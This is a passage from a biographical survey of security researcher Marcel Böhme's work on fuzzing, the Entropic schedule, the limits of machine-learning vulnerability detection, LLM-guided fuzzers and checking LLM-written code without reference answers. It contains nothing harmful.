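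Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines would reduce the time LibFuzzer needed to find the same bugs on the test suite from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. They divided every time stamp from their existing runs by the number of machines, rather than running 512 machines, and assumed that the machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead. This half of the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 512-fold speedup follows directly from that division.

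The finding about new bugs reflects how discoveries slowed over the recorded runs, so it does not follow from the assumption in the same way. Real machines also lose some time coordinating, so finding new bugs should take even more computing power in practice.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequence with a thought experiment in which Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines. It switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with 250 million machines could then expect to find at most five more in a month, provided the attacker uses the same fuzzer. That is reassuring for a defender with a large budget.

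The law describes a program that stays the same, but real programs keep changing. According to his CV, Böhme and X. Zhu explained in 2021 why new bug reports still kept arriving at a constant rate. Their fuzzer, AFLChurn, concentrates on code that programmers have changed recently or often. This work brought Böhme back to regression errors, which he had studied for his doctorate.

### Entropic: fuzzing where there is most to learn

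If adding machines helps so little, making the fuzzer more efficient is valuable. At the same conference, Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020) presented Entropic, a new power schedule for LibFuzzer, in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*. Valentin Manès and Sang Kil Cha worked at KAIST, a research university in South Korea. Böhme's DECRA fellowship helped fund both this work and the study with Falk.

LibFuzzer's old schedule favoured seeds that it had found recently. Entropic favours seeds whose mutations reveal the most about the program. It measures this with Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of average information:

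H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that an input shows behaviour i. Böhme and colleagues explain H with urns of coloured balls. If three quarters of the balls are white and the rest black, H is 0.56. With equal numbers of both, H is 0.69, because each draw is harder to predict. If half the balls are one colour and a quarter are each of two others, H is 1.04.

They also proved that entropy is linked to the speed of discovery. When each input shows exactly one behaviour, the entropy H equals the sum of Δ(n)/n over all n ≥ 1, where Δ(n) is the expected number of new behaviours that input n + 1 reveals, so discoveries early in a campaign add more to the entropy than late ones.

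Entropic keeps a tally of the behaviours that each seed's mutations have triggered. It calculates the seed's entropy from this tally and is more likely to pick seeds with higher entropy. AFLFast had instead used the rarity of a seed's own path. Because the mutations of a given seed always follow the same probabilities, its entropy does not have the adaptive bias that distorts estimates for the whole campaign.

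The plain formula failed in two ways when the team tried it. First, a seed that the fuzzer had never mutated had an empty tally and an entropy of zero, so the fuzzer would never pick it. Entropic therefore starts by treating all known behaviours as equally likely for a new seed, which gives the seed a high score until its tally indicates a lower one. Second, nearly every input triggers certain common behaviours, which obscured the differences between seeds. Entropic therefore ignores any behaviour that has appeared more often than a set threshold, though the best threshold varied from program to program.

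The main experiment compared Entropic with the original LibFuzzer on the same 263 OSS-Fuzz programs, with four six-hour runs each:

- Entropic covered more code on about 77 percent of the programs, and at least 10 percent more on about a quarter.
- On about half of the programs it needed less than half the time to match what LibFuzzer covered in six hours. On a quarter it needed 90 minutes or less.
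- The two were level after about ten minutes, and Entropic's lead grew from then on.

It makes sense that Entropic's lead grew, because almost any input finds something new at the start, and the choice of seed matters more once discoveries become scarce. The programs on which Entropic did worse had twice as many branches on average, and keeping the tallies takes more work when there are more branches.

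The evidence on bugs is weaker than the evidence on coverage. Entropic found most crashes sooner than LibFuzzer and found three bugs that LibFuzzer missed, but only a few percent of the runs crashed. Both fuzzers try to increase coverage, so a large gain in coverage need not mean an equally large gain in bugs found.

Google did its own evaluation of Entropic before inviting the team to add it to LibFuzzer. By the time the paper appeared, half of the fuzzing campaigns on more than 25,000 machines used Entropic. It later became LibFuzzer's default schedule, and the MPI Software Security group says it runs on 100,000 machines on the largest fuzzing platforms of Google and Microsoft.

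The paper won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award in 2020. SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the computing society ACM, selected it as a Research Highlight in 2021, and it became a Research Highlight in *Communications of the ACM*, the society's monthly magazine, in 2023. In the commentary printed with it, Gordon Fraser, Böhme's co-author on *The Fuzzing Book*, wrote that fuzzing researchers had until then competed on the number of bugs they found and offered little theory to explain their results. He praised this paper for offering a better schedule and explaining why it works.

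## Leading the software security group in Bochum, since 2021

In September 2021 Böhme returned to Germany to lead the Software Security group at MPI-SP, which dates its founding to May 2019. One part of the group studies the foundations of automatic bug finding, including the limits of existing techniques and what assurance testing can give when it finds no bugs, and the other part builds tools for practical use. The group says its tools have found more than 100 bugs in widely used software, over 70 of which have CVE numbers.

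Seongmin Lee, a research fellow from 2023 to 2025, worked with Böhme on the statistical part of the research before moving to the University of California, Los Angeles. Their ICLR 2025 paper, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, returned to the question of how much a sample has missed, which underlies residual risk.

Niklas Risse began his doctorate in 2022, with Kevin Borgolte of Ruhr University Bochum as co-advisor. Böhme, Borgolte and Konrad Rieck work together on a project on the limits of machine learning in finding vulnerabilities. It provides two doctoral positions within CASA, a Bochum-based research cluster on cyber security. Böhme also co-advised Philipp Görz, whose main advisor, Thorsten Holz, is now a director of MPI-SP. Roychoudhury, Böhme's former advisor, remains a co-author and spent a week with the group in 2024.

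### Testing copies of running systems

In December 2024 Böhme won a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council for the project AT_SCALE, "In-vivo Security Analysis at Scale". The grant is worth €2 million over five years, according to the MPI Software Security group's *All News* page.

The project responds to weaknesses in the two main ways of finding bugs automatically. Static analysis examines a model of the program without running it, so it reports bugs that do not exist and misses real ones. Fuzzing runs the program, but only on artificial inputs, so any statistical claim about whether bugs remain applies only to those inputs. Böhme's group wants to copy a system while it is running and experiment on the copies, leaving the original undisturbed. Its stated aim is to make millions of copies per second. CORDIS's *In vivo analysis solution for automated software security*, the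 European Union's description of the project, compares this approach to biology, where some behaviour appears only in a living organism.

A chat server might fail only when thousands of users are connected and one of them is changing a password. A fuzzer that restarts the server for every input would hardly ever create that situation, but a copy of a busy server may already be in it.

Böhme and Octavio Galland, a research assistant in the group until 2023, built AFLLive, an early tool of this kind, and presented it at ICSE 2025. AFLLive injects a fuzzer into a program and uses the program's real executions as starting points.

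A crash in a copy does not prove that the original program is vulnerable, because an attacker who controls only the program's inputs may be unable to bring the original into the same state. Gaetano Sapia, one of the doctoral students on the grant, addressed this "reachability gap" in a paper for ICSE 2026. According to a Bluesky summary that Böhme shared, the idea is to fuzz from a snapshot taken deep inside the program, then have an AI agent find a way to reach that point.

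### Detectors that could not recognise a fix

Whether code is dangerous often depends on the context around it, and Risse's work shows that machine-learning research had neglected this. Many researchers had trained models to classify single functions as vulnerable or not, and the best models reached about 70 percent accuracy on a standard benchmark.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six vulnerability detection models, all of them language models trained on code. Their main dataset, Devign, contains about 26,400 C functions from the multimedia software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU, 46 percent of them labelled vulnerable. For each vulnerable function, they retrieved the repaired version from the project's history. A model that recognises the flaw should label the original function vulnerable and the repaired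 version not vulnerable.

| Model | Accuracy on the standard test | Accuracy on vulnerable and repaired pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% |

A model that always gave both versions the same answer would score 50 percent. CodeBERT scored 29.4 percent, so it must have called the vulnerable version safe and the repaired one vulnerable in at least 41 percent of the pairs. Training the models on pairs raised their average accuracy on pairs to 59.8 percent, but the retrained models scored only 55.9 percent on the standard test.

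Risse and Böhme also altered the test functions without changing what they do, for example by reordering parameters or inserting comments. The models' average accuracy on Devign fell by 2.5 percentage points. Training on code altered in the same way recovered 69 percent of the loss, but training on code altered in a different way increased the loss to 3.2 points. The models had adapted to the alterations they were trained on without becoming robust to others.

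The labels are a weakness of the study. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and could confirm only 68. A wrongly labelled function has no flaw to recognise, so bad labels would pull a good detector's score on the pairs towards 50 percent, but not below it. They therefore cannot explain the worst results.

### A function without its surroundings

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) questioned the task set for machine-learning vulnerability detectors. They surveyed 81 papers on these detectors from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and found that in 88 percent of them, models had to judge functions in isolation.

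One of their examples is a function that divides by a number it receives from its caller. If the number is zero, the program crashes. But every caller might check for zero first, and nothing inside the function shows whether they do.

To find out how common this is, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 were the source of a vulnerability. To establish that, the researchers needed information from outside the function in all 151 cases, most often how another function behaved or which values a caller could pass in. The team then took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a context in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

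That left the high scores to explain. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on nothing but how often each word appeared in a function, which took 30 minutes on a laptop. They compared it with the best published models using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions found, and runs from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Best published model | Word counts only |
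|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

A program can therefore score well on BigVul and Devign without analyzing what the code does. As Risse and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that the published models worked that way. The same method failed on DiverseVul.

Böhme's claim in his CV that the paper "renders almost all existing work as invalid" goes somewhat too far. The manual study shows that nobody can be certain about a function in isolation, but a detector could still be useful if it estimated the risk well, since a missing check is a warning sign even when some caller might make up for it. The test on repaired functions is better evidence that the six models could not even estimate risk well.

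### What AI agents do differently

Neither study tested an AI agent that can read a whole project and run it. The six models from 2023 produced only a probability for one function. As a stronger task, Risse and colleagues proposed producing a test case that demonstrates the attack in the real program. By 2026, AI agents were doing this kind of work.

*Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes AFuzz, a system of four LLM agents that starts from a known bug. It works out how the bug arises, searches a codebase for places with a similar root cause and forms a hypothesis about each suspicious one. It then runs test code to look for a crash or a failed internal check, and a final agent independently verifies the result. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) presents another multi-agent system, which finds and reproduces vulnerabilities, and *Mjolnir* (2026) applies agents to firmware and hardware designs.

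Neither of Risse's criticisms applies to these agents. They can look up the context that a single function lacks, and a crash in the real program is evidence that counting words can't provide. The two studies are therefore a poor guide to what AI can find in 2026, but their warning about scores from function-level benchmarks still holds. Researchers still work on those benchmarks. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) adds context from other functions, and *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) continues the criticism.

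### Language models inside the fuzzer

Böhme's group also uses LLMs in its own tools. AFLNet, the protocol fuzzer from his Monash years, mutates recorded messages, but a server rejects most messages that break its rules. An email server, for instance, requires the sender and the recipient before it accepts the text. The rules are usually public, but they are written for people, in documents that can run to hundreds of pages.

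Meng, Mirchev and colleagues (2024) used LLMs to obtain this knowledge in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, a collaboration between Böhme and Roychoudhury's group in Singapore. Their tool, ChatAFL, extends AFLNet by querying ChatGPT about the structure and order of messages. It uses the answers to build message grammars and predict which message should come next. According to *MultiFuzz* (2025), a paper on a later protocol fuzzer, ChatAFL covered significantly more code and protocol states than AFLNet and NSFuzz, another protocol fuzzer. A wrong answer from the LLM does little harm because it wastes some inputs, but ChatAFL still identifies bugs from the server's behaviour.

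In a paper for the security conference S&P 2026, Böhme, Lee, Haoxin Tu and others applied the same idea to symbolic execution. Their tool, Cottontail, uses an LLM to generate inputs that must follow a strict format.

### Checking code without a correct answer

When an LLM writes a program, a tester often has no correct version to compare it with. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) proposed having the LLM solve the same task several times and checking whether the programs produce the same outputs.

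Let E be the probability that a program the LLM writes for a task gives a wrong output on a typical input. Let I, the "incoherence", be the probability that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on such an input. If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most E + E. Therefore:

I ≤ 2E

If the programs' outputs differ 20 percent of the time, the error is at least 10 percent, and a tester can establish this without knowing any correct output.

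Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 LLMs, from the small Ministral 8B to Claude 4 Opus, on the short Python tasks of two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task they generated ten programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs, which they made by mutating the benchmark's test inputs. They used the benchmarks' reference solutions only to check the results.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
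| Number of tasks | 426 | 164 |
| Share of tasks with errors that incoherence detected | 69% | 66% |
| Average error over all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error where the programs agreed | 19% | 5% |

When the generated programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, but they can also agree and all be wrong, because an LLM may misunderstand a task the same way every time. Among the MBPP tasks without disagreement, the average error was still high, at 19 percent. With GPT-4o on MBPP, generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised the detection rate from 72 to 81 percent and the cost from about $9 to $44.

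The method also flags a task without showing which program is wrong. It is guaranteed to raise no false alarms only if each input has exactly one correct output. If the task description is ambiguous, two reasonable programs can produce different outputs for the same input.

Ranking the 16 LLMs by incoherence also gave almost the same order as ranking them with reference solutions, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Valentin and colleagues conclude that incoherence could replace reference solutions in benchmarks. However, the models differed widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among models of similar ability.

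The AI conference AAAI accepted the paper for 2026. AAAI had introduced AI-written reviews that year, and Böhme had written on Bluesky in October 2025 that he did not think they benefited scientific progress at all. He promised to review the AI's review if the paper was accepted, and did so in November. He began with mild criticism, writing that the review's summary covered the most important points but left out why the question was interesting.

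### Why no guarantee is final

Incoherence and residual risk both give limited assurances, each tied to a particular set of inputs. A mathematical proof seems to offer more, because it covers every case. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that even a proof cannot settle whether a real system is secure. He identifies nine obstacles in three groups:

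- **Defining security.** Nobody can list every property that a secure system needs, and turning a known property into a precise check can leave gaps.
- **Reasoning about the system.** Every method relies on assumptions and simplified models, many results hold only for some cases, and some questions have no general solution.
- **People and trust.** Each tool that checks a system needs checking itself, people disagree about what counts as a flaw, and security depends on incentives.

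His most telling example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show, among other things, that it keeps secrets confidential. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing, appeared about four years later. The proof was logically sound, but its definition of confidentiality did not include timing.

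Adding a rule that running time must not depend on secrets does not prevent every leak, because each processor optimisation can leak timing in its own way. Böhme, the MPI-SP directors Gilles Barthe and Peter Schwabe, and others built a tool that tests cryptographic code for such leaks on possible future processor designs.

Since he expects every defence to have a gap, Böhme recommends a loop:

1. Find evidence that a system is insecure despite its defence, ideally a working attack.
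2. Repair the system, and also change the defence so that it accounts for this attack.
3. Look for the next piece of evidence.

Ordinary patching often stops after the first half of step 2. Böhme compares defences to fishing nets, which always let some fish through but can be mended after each escape. He takes the idea from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who described science and mathematics as advancing through counterexamples.

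The security researchers Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot had already argued that no proof can show a real system to be invulnerable. Böhme agrees, but he thinks counterexamples can keep narrowing the gap between proof and reality, which Herley and van Oorschot regard as insurmountable.

His boldest claim, that one must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system, is better treated as a working rule than as a finding, because the examples show that credible guarantees have failed but not that every large system has a flaw. The loop also works only if defenders find the next attack before someone uses it. Agents such as AFuzz automate part of that search, but attackers can use them too.

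Böhme presented his view of the field in a keynote at the RAID conference in 2024, and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it as an opinion piece in 2025. With Eric Bodden, Cristian Cadar and others, he also wrote an invited paper on software security in 2030 for the journal ACM TOSEM.

### Honours, duties and present post

The study of side channels on future processors won a distinguished paper award at CCS 2024, and *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* won one at ISSTA 2025. ICLR selected the paper on unseen data as a Spotlight, a distinction for the top 5 percent of accepted papers. Böhme also received a Google Open Source Peer Award in 2023 and is an ACM Distinguished Member, according to his biography on a conference website.

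Böhme's own pages give different years for his Outstanding Young Computing Alumni Award from NUS. His CV gives 2024 in its summary but 2022 in its list of awards, and his biography gives 2022. His group announced the award in February 2024, so the most likely explanation is that he received the 2022 award in early 2024.

Böhme co-chaired the programme committee of ASE 2025, which had 325 members and handled about 1,200 submissions. He took the same role for ISSTA 2026 and was due to give a keynote at ISEC 2026.

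He has promoted a two-stage way of reviewing research at TOSEM and at a fuzzing workshop he co-chairs. Reviewers first judge the question and the planned experiment, regardless of how strong any early results look. After the experiment, they check whether the researchers followed the plan. This gives researchers less reason to hide a disappointing result or adjust an experiment until it succeeds.

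Böhme has been deputy ombudsperson for MPI-SP since 2023. Since 2025, he has also represented the research group leaders of the Max Planck Society's Chemistry, Physics and Technology Section and sat on the commission that advises the section on strategy.

Böhme still leads the Software Security group in Bochum. MPI-SP's *Faculty* page lists him as tenure-track and his colleague Cătălin Hrițcu as tenured, but the page is undated and does not yet include Holz, so it may be out of date.
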